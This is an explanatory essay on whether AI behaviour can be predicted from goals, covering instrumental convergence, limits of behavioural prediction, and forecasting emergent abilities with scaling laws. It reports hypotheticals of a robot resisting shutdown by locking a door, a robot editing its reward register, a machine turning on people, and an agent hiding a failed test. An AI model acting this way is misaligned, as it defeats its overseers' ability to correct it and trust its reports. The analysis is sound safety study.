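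An opponent could still predict the computer's moves by taking what Dennett called the "intentional stance", which means treating the computer as if it wanted to win and knew the rules and the position. The opponent works out the best move and predicts that the computer will make it. The opponent doesn't have to decide whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, since the calculation is the same either way. People predict animals this way too. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go to the cheese without having studied mice.

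Predicting an agent's behavior from its goals is usually better for ruling actions out than for picking one. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) estimated that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical chess position have any merit, out of a much larger number of legal moves. Similarly, an observer may be very confident about which side a politician will take in a speech, though nobody can predict the exact words.

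Ignoring detail can also make predictions easier to reach and less sensitive to small changes. Dennett imagines someone overhearing Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She learns that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The eavesdropper can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew only physics would have to calculate the path of every vehicle on the way, including one that the car narrowly misses. The eavesdropper's prediction would still hold if the caller took a different route or went to a different wine shop, because the caller would still be trying to get home with the wine.

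Dennett advised predictors to start by assuming that a system is fully rational and to lower that estimate when it shows flaws. A more competent system needs fewer of these corrections. But Dennett also called such predictions "very precarious", because they can fail even when the system makes no mistakes. The predictor may be wrong about the system's goals or knowledge, several actions may be equally good, or the predictor may not be skilled enough to find the best one. Greater competence removes only the system's own mistakes, and Vinge's argument about chess suggests that the predictor's lack of skill becomes a bigger problem as the system improves.

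### Why a machine might become more rational than a person

People are often irrational, which makes it hard to predict their actions from their goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that this would be less of a problem with advanced machines. In a 2007 talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, he described economics as a way to predict even an AI that rewrites itself. Such an AI might at first seem extremely unpredictable, he said, because someone who understands today's version may not understand the next.

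Economists describe a rational agent by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and by the probabilities the agent assigns to those outcomes. The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

*EU*(*a*) = sum over outcomes *o* of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Omohundro expects machines to behave this way because agents that don't can waste resources. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If each trip costs $10, a traveller who starts in Palo Alto and follows these preferences ends up back there $30 poorer.

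Evolution removes such weaknesses only when animals run into them. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper for hours every day for a month, because its ancestors had never encountered a shiny bumper. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for weaknesses in advance and remove them. He concluded that economic theory would describe AIs much better than it describes people, and that the way to predict such a machine is to find the action that most increases its expected utility.

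In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used this method to predict behaviour that no programmer had intended. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include tendencies to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

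His favourite example was a robot that plays chess. Suppose its utility is the number of games it will win from now on. It expects to win 20 more before its owner switches it off tonight, and another 1,000 if it stays on. Locking the door would take time in which it could win 5 games, but has a 30% chance of keeping the owner out. Its expected utility is 20 if it keeps playing and 15 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 315 if it locks the door. So we can predict that it will lock the door, though nobody programmed it to care about survival.

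Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post hosted by Utrecht University, rejects this view. An ordinary chess program does seem a poor example. It considers only legal moves, so making it search faster or deeper would only improve its chess. Omohundro's prediction requires a machine that can reason about how its actions affect the world outside the game. AI agents are closer to this than a chess program like Stockfish is.

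His argument also relies heavily on knowing the exact utility function. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, pointed out that a chess robot would probably store its number of wins in an internal register. A robot whose goal is to win games will play chess, but one whose goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible can stop playing and increase the number directly. Someone who had only watched these two robots play might see no difference between them until one got the chance to edit its register.

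### Three routes to predicting a superintelligence

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach, so nobody can assume that it will share human interests. Although this seems to make prediction harder, Bostrom thought people could still predict something about a superintelligence, and he suggested three ways to do it.

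The first way is to infer the machine's goal from what its designers wanted, which again assumes that they succeeded in giving it that goal. If designers can reliably give machines the goals they intend, people could predict a machine's behaviour before it exists. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so what its developers wanted is weaker evidence of its goal.

Bostrom's second way would apply to a machine made by copying a particular person's brain in fine detail. The person's friends might be able to say a lot about what the copy would want, perhaps even after someone had enhanced its intelligence. Bostrom urged caution because the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt the person's values. Nobody has yet made such a copy.

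The last way to predict a machine's behavior requires almost no knowledge of its final goal. Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals would help with nearly any final goal, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis, and credited Omohundro's papers with the underlying idea. He listed five such goals: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both benefit from more computers.

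Bostrom thought this way of predicting would become more useful as machines became more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. An unintelligent machine built to make paperclips might never realise that it can't make them once someone switches it off.

He allowed for many exceptions. An agent might deliberately change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. Some agents may need little intelligence of their own, such as one with good advisers, or a sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once the larva has fixed itself to a rock for life. Agents that lack easy ways of getting resources, or that have powerful rivals, may not find it worthwhile to seek more. But even a machine with a modest goal, such as having exactly 32 paperclips, might keep acquiring resources to check its count again and again if it had no better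 use for them.

Even where the thesis holds, it predicts only a general tendency. Bostrom wrote that convergent reasons do not make an agent's behaviour "easily predictable", because a superintelligence could pursue these intermediate goals in ways people would never think of. The chess robot might lock the door, copy itself to another computer or talk its owner into buying a backup battery, so someone who expects it to protect itself still doesn't know what to guard against. An article from IEET, a technology think tank, claims only that convergence makes superintelligent AIs "slightly more predictable from a human standpoint".

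Intelligence makes an agent more likely to follow the general tendency, but it also gives the agent more ways to do so, which makes each particular act harder to predict.

### What if we know nothing about the goals?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that even the general tendencies follow from rationality alone. Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources, technology and so on would be useful to an agent from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them, though people often conflate the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

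The chess robot wouldn't try to survive if locking the door had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping the owner out, even though survival would be just as useful to it as before. Locking the door would have an expected utility of 15 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 16, which is less than the 20 the robot gets by playing on. Someone might reply that a superintelligence could do anything easily and with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis warns against.

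To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she is more likely to choose some actions than others. Rationality alone rules out very little. Gallow proves that for any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires would make the first more rational and infinitely many others would make the second more rational. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire advanced technology would only delay her.

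This doesn't refute Bostrom, who claimed only that certain behaviour is likely. When Gallow turns to probabilities, he finds that Sia is more likely than chance to choose actions that leave less to luck, that preserve her desires, and that give her more choices later. He finds no similar bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such.

The first bias can be very weak. Suppose Sia has three buttons. Two of them each lead to a certain outcome, and the third tosses a coin to decide between two other outcomes. If we draw the desirability of each outcome independently from the same bell curve, she chooses the coin-toss button about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. The coin toss is chosen less often because its value is the average of two outcomes' desirabilities, which is less likely to be extremely high. Someone who knew only that Sia was perfectly rational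 would predict her choice hardly better than someone who gave each button a one-in-three chance.

The bias towards more choices can be much stronger. If one door leads to a single outcome and the other leads to a room where Sia can pick from 99, there is a 99% chance that her favourite of the 100 is in the room. This should worry people who expect to be able to switch machines off, if being off leaves a machine one outcome and staying on leaves it many. Gallow accepts that having more choices can coincide with survival or power in a particular decision, but says they are different things. For example, a job can pay more but leave less choice about how to spend the day.

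How much this helps Bostrom depends on what decisions real machines will face, and Gallow admits that some of the results vary with the decision. A choice between three unlabelled buttons involves nothing like a bank account or a power station, so the absence of a general bias towards resources doesn't show that machines with access to such things won't seek them. The assumption of random desires is also artificial. Gallow grants it for the sake of argument, but notes that an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

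Rationality therefore makes an agent much easier to predict when we know what it wants than when we don't, but we still have to find out what it wants.

### Do more capable language models have more consistent preferences?

Nobody can predict an agent from its preferences unless those preferences are fairly consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) analysed language models' choices across many scenarios to test whether each model's stated preferences fit a single utility function. The preferences appeared to become more coherent as models became more capable.

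Consistency of this kind would help a predictor a great deal. Suppose a model is asked which of two outcomes it prefers, for each of the 45 possible pairs of ten outcomes. If it answered at random, its answers would fit a single ranking about once in ten million times. If it does have a ranking, 22 well-chosen questions are enough to discover it, and the other 23 answers can be predicted from it.

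But the ranking helps only if it stays the same when people ask differently. If the questioner always listed each pair in alphabetical order, a model that always picked the first option would look perfectly consistent, but its "preferences" would reverse if someone swapped the order. A fair test has to vary both the order and the wording.

A model's answers may also be a poor guide to what it does, even when they are consistent. A model that reliably ranks honesty above finishing a task might still hide a failed test when it works as a coding agent. Consistent preferences can also be bad. *Utility Engineering* treats their appearance partly as a warning, because they may include values that developers never intended, and adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it.

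### A perfectly competent agent that nobody can predict

Even when a machine is extremely competent and has a clear goal that we know, we often can't predict what it will do in a new environment by watching what it does now. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), of Google DeepMind, proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They start from Dennett's idea of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs, and ask how much an observer who sees only the system's behaviour can predict this way.

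They assume that the AI acts as if it had an internal model of how things cause one another and picked the decision with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume that it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are exactly right in the environment where people have observed it. The observer sees the results of every available decision, so the AI must sometimes have tried each of them. In that environment, the observer can predict the AI's choice by working out which decision does best.

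The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to make as many patients well as possible. Blood pressure also affects the disease. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer can't see which type a patient is.

| Type | Good blood pressure? | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Ill | Well |
| 2 | No | Ill | Well |
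| 3 | No | Well | Ill |
| 4 | Yes | Well | Well |
| 5 | No | Ill | Ill |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. It would be natural to expect the AI to keep choosing treatment 1.

The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, since their blood pressure was already good. Nobody has seen a patient of type 2, 3 or 5 with good blood pressure, so the AI could believe different things about them without contradicting any observation. Bellot and colleagues built two internal models that both produce the table above.

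| Internal model | Predicted success of treatment 0 with the second drug | Predicted success of treatment 1 with the second drug | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% (type 4) | 80% (types 1, 3, 4 and 5) | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% (types 2, 3, 4 and 5) | 40% (types 1 and 4) | Treatment 0 |

An AI with either model would have behaved the same way in every case so far, so more records of the same kind would not show which model it has.

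The observer can still work out limits on how much better or worse the AI might consider treatment 1 than treatment 0. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all patients of types 2, 3 and 5, while treatment 0 works for all of them. Treatment 1 then succeeds for 40% of patients and treatment 0 for 80%, a difference of −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it succeeds for only 20% of patients and treatment 1 succeeds for everyone, a difference of 0.8. The AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. With no data, the range would be −1 to 1. The observations narrow the range, but it still includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

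### When can an observer rule something out?

Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can prove that there is at least one decision it will not take. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision except one. The two are equivalent when there are only two possible decisions, but very different when there are a hundred. Weak predictability could be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

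Their Theorem 1 says exactly when this is possible, if the new situation fixes some variable at a particular value, as the second drug does with blood pressure. An observer can rule out a decision if and only if some other decision does better even when every unobserved case goes as badly as possible for that alternative and as well as possible for the decision in question. Where the result is either good or bad and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, this means that decision *d* rules out decision *d** when

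*P_d*(good result and *z*) > *P_d**(good result and *z*) + 1 − *P_d**(*z*)

Here *z* is the value the intervention fixes, and the probabilities come from the observed environment. To rule out treatment 0 in the medical example, 0.4 would have to exceed 0.2 + 0.6, and it falls short by 0.4. To rule out treatment 1, 0.2 would have to exceed 0.4 + 0.6, and it falls short by 0.8.

The "if and only if" means that no cleverer analysis of the same data could settle whether the AI would take the decision when the inequality fails for every alternative. In that case, there are internal models that fit everything the observer has seen but give different predictions about the decision.

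In the example, among patients with good blood pressure, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. By the formula, if more than two-thirds of the observed patients had good blood pressure, instead of 40%, the observer could rule out treatment 0. An AI is easier to predict in a new situation if the circumstances there were common where people watched it.

Watching a grounded AI in several environments also narrows the range of interpretations that fit its behavior. Dennett had made a similar point about thermostats. A simple thermostat's states have no definite meaning, because it could just as well be controlling the water in a tank. As we add eyes, knowledge of geography and a way to buy fuel, fewer interpretations fit, until in practice only one does.

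Other results of Bellot and colleagues are less encouraging. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but the nature of the change is unknown, the observer can't rule anything out, however much past behaviour they have seen. Knowing how common each blood pressure is in the new population helps somewhat. If the share of patients with the relevant blood pressure rises from 40% to 90%, the lower limits on the two treatments' advantages are −0.55 and −1, so both choices are still possible.

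### Is the competent agent easier to predict than the clumsy one?

In the medical example, Bellot and colleagues first assumed that the AI's beliefs about its familiar environment were exactly right, then allowed a modest error (a distance of up to 0.1 between the believed and actual probabilities). The two limits moved from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. The range of possible preferences was therefore wider for the less accurate AI, as Dennett's account would suggest, but the difference was small compared with the uncertainty that remained for the accurate one.

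An AI that doesn't reliably choose the best option is also harder to predict. If it detects only large differences between decisions, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by a similarly large margin.

Uncertainty about the goal can make the AI even harder to predict. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure says a patient is well. The limits that Bellot and colleagues calculate are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, both limits fall to −1, so watching the AI gives no information about its choice in the new situation, however competent it is. Omohundro's two chess robots are an example, since a long record of excellent play wouldn't show which of them would edit its register. Bostrom described a more dangerous example,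 a machine that cooperates with people as long as that helps it calculate more digits of pi, then turns on them when it no longer does.

Behaviour also reveals little about some of the beliefs behind it. Bellot and colleagues consider a definition of fairness based on whether the AI thinks the result would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. They prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with the AI intending to be fair in this sense, and that an observer can never establish that it is close to fair.

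These limits apply to observers whose only evidence is the AI's behaviour. Knowing which causes affect which outcomes narrows the range, and an engineer who could read the AI's internal model might not need to infer it at all. The hospital could also try both treatments on patients taking the second drug and let the AI learn from the results. If the AI learned the effects accurately, it would choose whichever treatment worked better, and the doctors could predict that choice from their own records. But they would have to realise beforehand that the second drug might matter.

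## Do new abilities appear without warning as models grow?

A company planning a language model bigger than any it has trained can't test it yet, so it must extrapolate from smaller models. Researchers can use this method to forecast the new model's average error in predicting text very accurately. Since 2022, they have disagreed about how well anyone can forecast its particular abilities.

### The part that grows smoothly

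Researchers call this average error the loss. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then average over all the tokens in the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave each of them 0.11 would have a loss of about 2.2, so lower is better.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models that already exist, that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the training compute *C*. For compute it often has the form

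*L*(*C*) = *aC^b* + *c*

The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because no one can always predict how a sentence will continue. If *b* were −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the first term by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares compute, data and model size to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The loss keeps falling if developers increase all three together, but too little of one limits the gains from increasing the others. Companies can therefore estimate how far an expensive training run will lower the loss before they pay for it.

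The same paper contrasts this with how suddenly a specific ability can appear. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues liken the contrast to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

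A smooth average loss can hide a jump in one ability because each ability contributes so little to the average. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.5. The overall loss would fall by only 0.000045, too little to see on a graph.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

OpenAI tried to forecast more than the loss when it trained GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted the formula above to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any of its partial results, they very accurately predicted its final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

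They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. For this they used a second power law:

−(average of log pass rate) = *α* × *C*^(−*k*)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. OpenAI recorded the predictions before training finished. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and it reports that the predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

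The six groups left out the 15 hardest problems. The formula required every model in the fit to solve every problem at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and very low pass rates are hard to measure. So OpenAI forecast how much an existing ability would improve, but made no forecast for the hardest problems, where a new ability was most likely to appear.

In Hindsight Neglect, another of OpenAI's tests, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, when luck has made the result misleading. Among smaller models, the larger ones had done worse. Anyone extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

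### Abilities that small models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples and listed the smallest scale at which each had appeared.

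| Ability | Model | Weights | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better on maths word problems by writing out a chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word means the same thing in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

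Some experts had already been wrong about the last of these. When the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing at it, its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was to blame, and suggested trying another design. Google's PaLM later succeeded without a redesign, when its developers increased it from 62 billion weights to 540 billion.

The size at which an ability appears differs between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) stayed close to it. Better training data may be part of the reason. A developer therefore can't use the table to predict the size at which its next model will learn to add.

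### An answer thirty tokens long

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is 30 tokens long and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*³⁰.

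| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per token rises by a tenth and the score rises about seventeenfold. The model in the first row would get roughly one answer in 800 right. On a 100-question test it would most likely score zero, and its developers might conclude that it had no ability.

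Scoring can also create jumps on multiple-choice questions, even though the answer is only a single letter. The model gets the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.24 to 0.28 and passes those of the other three options, the score for the question goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that mixing easy and hard questions in one benchmark can also produce an apparent threshold that neither group shows on its own.

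Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them, the jumps became steady improvement. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing score. They had only four model sizes to test, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, a gap that would make almost any improvement look abrupt.

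They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked there by hand appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. They also deliberately produced an apparent emergent ability in an image classifier. Its steady improvement looked sudden once they gave it credit only for getting several images right in a row.

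The 30-token calculation is a simplification because it treats a model's errors as independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. They also do not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and claim only that some of the reported ones seem to be mirages.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss was improving at model sizes where the scores were still flat. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because they couldn't use the improvement in loss to predict the size at which the scores would rise sharply.

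### What the smoother score can't settle

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues against relying on measures that improve smoothly, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number may go to a stranger, and a repair to the floatformat bug counts only if it passes the tests. The paper also suggests that researchers may find a smooth measure only after they have seen the jump.

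In principle, a forecaster could predict accuracy per token and then calculate the score, but the prediction would have to be very precise. If someone predicts 0.95 for the 30-token answer and is off by up to 0.01, the score could be anywhere from 16% to 29%. For a 300-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 0.99 gives a score of about 5%, while 0.999 gives about 74%, so an error of less than one percentage point separates a model that nearly always fails from one that usually succeeds.

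The assumption that errors are independent also becomes less realistic for longer tasks. A coding agent that runs tests can notice and fix a mistake, which makes *p*³⁰⁰ far too low an estimate of its chance of success. It may also misread the bug at the start and get everything after that wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that there is often a smooth trend to extrapolate, which is a good reason to doubt that an ability came from nowhere, but this doesn't mean anyone could have predicted when the ability would become useful.

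### Jumps that remain

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two sets of maths problems, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

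Du and colleagues repeated the exam questions with two smoother scores. The probability the models gave to the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score started improving before then, which seems to support Schaeffer, but a model can improve its Brier score just by being less confident in its guesses.

A developer who knew the threshold could combine it with a scaling law to calculate how much compute the ability would take. But the threshold is hard to locate by testing models that haven't reached it. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers can't assume it applies to their models.

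Models can also change abruptly during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 models. Every model with more than one layer changed suddenly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The benefit these models got from earlier parts of a text rose from less than 0.15 units of loss to about 0.4. At the same point, they developed "induction heads", components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it.

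This change was sudden but predictable. Someone who had seen it at about the same stage in 33 models would have expected it in the 34th, much as physicists can say how big an atomic pile has to be before it runs away. Anyone who knows the stage at which a jump happens can predict it, though people in the emergence debate often treat abruptness and unpredictability as the same thing.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several measures with no built-in threshold jump at the same moment in training. The choice of score seems to explain some of the reported cases but not all, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work, concludes.

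### The luck of the training run

Most graphs of emergence show one model of each size, but training involves chance because it starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random starting point. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers.

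At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, more of them were in the successful group. The average score rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Someone who trained one model of each size might therefore see a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on luck. The two groups also appeared under a smooth measure of error, so the scoring hadn't created them.

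The experiments did show one real threshold, in the number of layers. No single-layer model, however wide, learned to handle the longer numbers, and successes appeared abruptly once models had about three layers. Most runs at that size still failed, so a developer whose only attempt failed could easily have concluded that the ability needed a much larger model than it did.

Training a large model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues took two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and scrambled their final layers in 80 different ways. They then trained each copy further on news text with some exam questions mixed in. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, copies of the 0.5-billion-weight model split into two groups. One scored close to zero because it hadn't learned to reply with one of the options, and the other scored 25%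 or more. All copies of the 1.5-billion-weight model did about as well as guessing or better. These results are evidence about learning a test's format more than about learning anything difficult.

In these experiments, as models grew, the result of training first became less predictable and then more predictable. The result is easy to forecast when every run fails or every run succeeds, and hardest when about half succeed. An experiment on turning English statements into questions illustrates the middle stage. Nearly all the three-layer models scored around 70%. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but a few scored 0% because they had learned a wrong rule and applied it consistently.

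A company that can afford only one large training run should therefore forecast a probability of success. It can test the model afterwards to find out whether the run succeeded.

### How often do the forecasts work?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores on each followed a simple trend as the loss fell. Scores on only 18 (39%) did. On the rest, models got worse as they grew, improved and then declined, improved suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

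Small changes in method could also alter the trend. Two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. One group's scores followed a regular trend, while the other's went up and down. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed better.

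The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit one simple kind of formula, not the share of abilities that people can forecast. A task that followed a perfect S-shaped curve would count as a failure. Lourie and colleagues say better techniques might overcome the problem, and several groups have since reported some.

The usual method predicts the loss from the compute, then the score from the loss, so an error in the first stage carries over into the second. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a power law relating the logarithm of accuracy directly to the training budget extrapolated better than the two-stage method in tests on models with up to 17 billion weights.

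*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's scores instead of choosing a formula. On 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network relies partly on the model's scores from earlier in training, so it is better suited to forecasting the rest of a run than to helping decide whether to start one.

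Neither method helps much when small models score zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026) noted that nobody had tested the earlier approaches on the hard reasoning benchmarks where zero scores are most likely, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

### Giving small models a hint

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information out of models that score close to zero. They make the problems easier by degrees. In one version the model sees the first part of a worked solution, and in another it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that has the solution in front of it influences the choice of each token.

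Accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint, even for models that can't do the original problems. A bigger hint also has much the same effect as a bigger model. If we leave out the adjustments for a minimum and maximum score, the formula is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃

Here *C* is the logarithm (base 10) of the training compute and *H* is the size of the hint. Suppose the fitted values of *β*₁ and *β*₂ were 2 and 10. Raising *H* by 0.2 would then add 2 to *z*, as would using ten times the compute, which raises *C* by 1. The small models with hints stand in for large models without them. To forecast a large model, the researchers put in its compute and set *H* to zero.

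The researchers tested this on Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in training compute. The smaller models solve at most about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, and the version of their method that has a stronger model's help, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times as much. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models a hundred times larger to the fit barely improved it.

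Forecasting with hints also worked on released chatbots, with harder benchmarks such as the AIME, a mathematics competition. Given the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the standard method predicted that the 32-billion-weight model would get nearly everything right. That model got 12% right, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks compared, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

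Chance affected these results too. When the researchers used a single training run at most levels of compute instead of averaging three, the mean error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also requires a written solution to every problem, and most of the model families weren't designed for this kind of study.

Still, the result makes it harder to infer that an ability was unpredictable just because small models lacked it. A score of zero can hide a good deal of evidence, which researchers can sometimes uncover. But they can give hints only for problems they have already thought of, and they can't forecast an ability that nobody has written a test for.

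### Reasoning models

Much of the improvement in models now comes from what developers do after the first stage of training. Bengio and colleagues mention refining models for specific tasks and letting them use more computing power while they answer. The formula for GPT-4's loss has no term for either, so a company that could predict next year's loss precisely still might not know how much an extra month of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, would improve the model.

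The forecasts for released chatbots covered models that had been through this later training, but they predicted a larger model from smaller ones in the same family. They didn't predict what a new training method would do. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that hints will eventually help make the effects of reinforcement learning predictable, but they haven't tried this.

Extra training can also help researchers forecast new abilities. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which Snell and colleagues gave models different amounts of training on a particular task and fitted a law to the results. Small models often learned the task early when trained on it directly, which gives some warning that larger models may learn it without that training.

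Sometimes an ability appears without further training, because someone finds a better way to use the model. Asking for a chain of thought immediately made large models better at maths word problems. The Google DeepMind paper notes that a company deliberately chooses to adopt such a technique internally, so its staff can test the model again when they do. That is less reassuring for a model whose weights are public, since anyone might find the next technique.

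### Surprising abilities and surprising conduct

A new ability can surprise people and still make a model's behaviour easier to predict. Before GPT-3, few people would have forecast that a language model could add three-digit numbers. Yet anyone with a calculator can predict the largest version's answer to such a sum about 80% of the time, while the smaller versions' wrong answers are hard to guess. People sometimes cite emergent abilities as evidence that nobody can predict what an AI will do, but failing to foresee an ability is different from being unable to predict how a model with that ability will behave.

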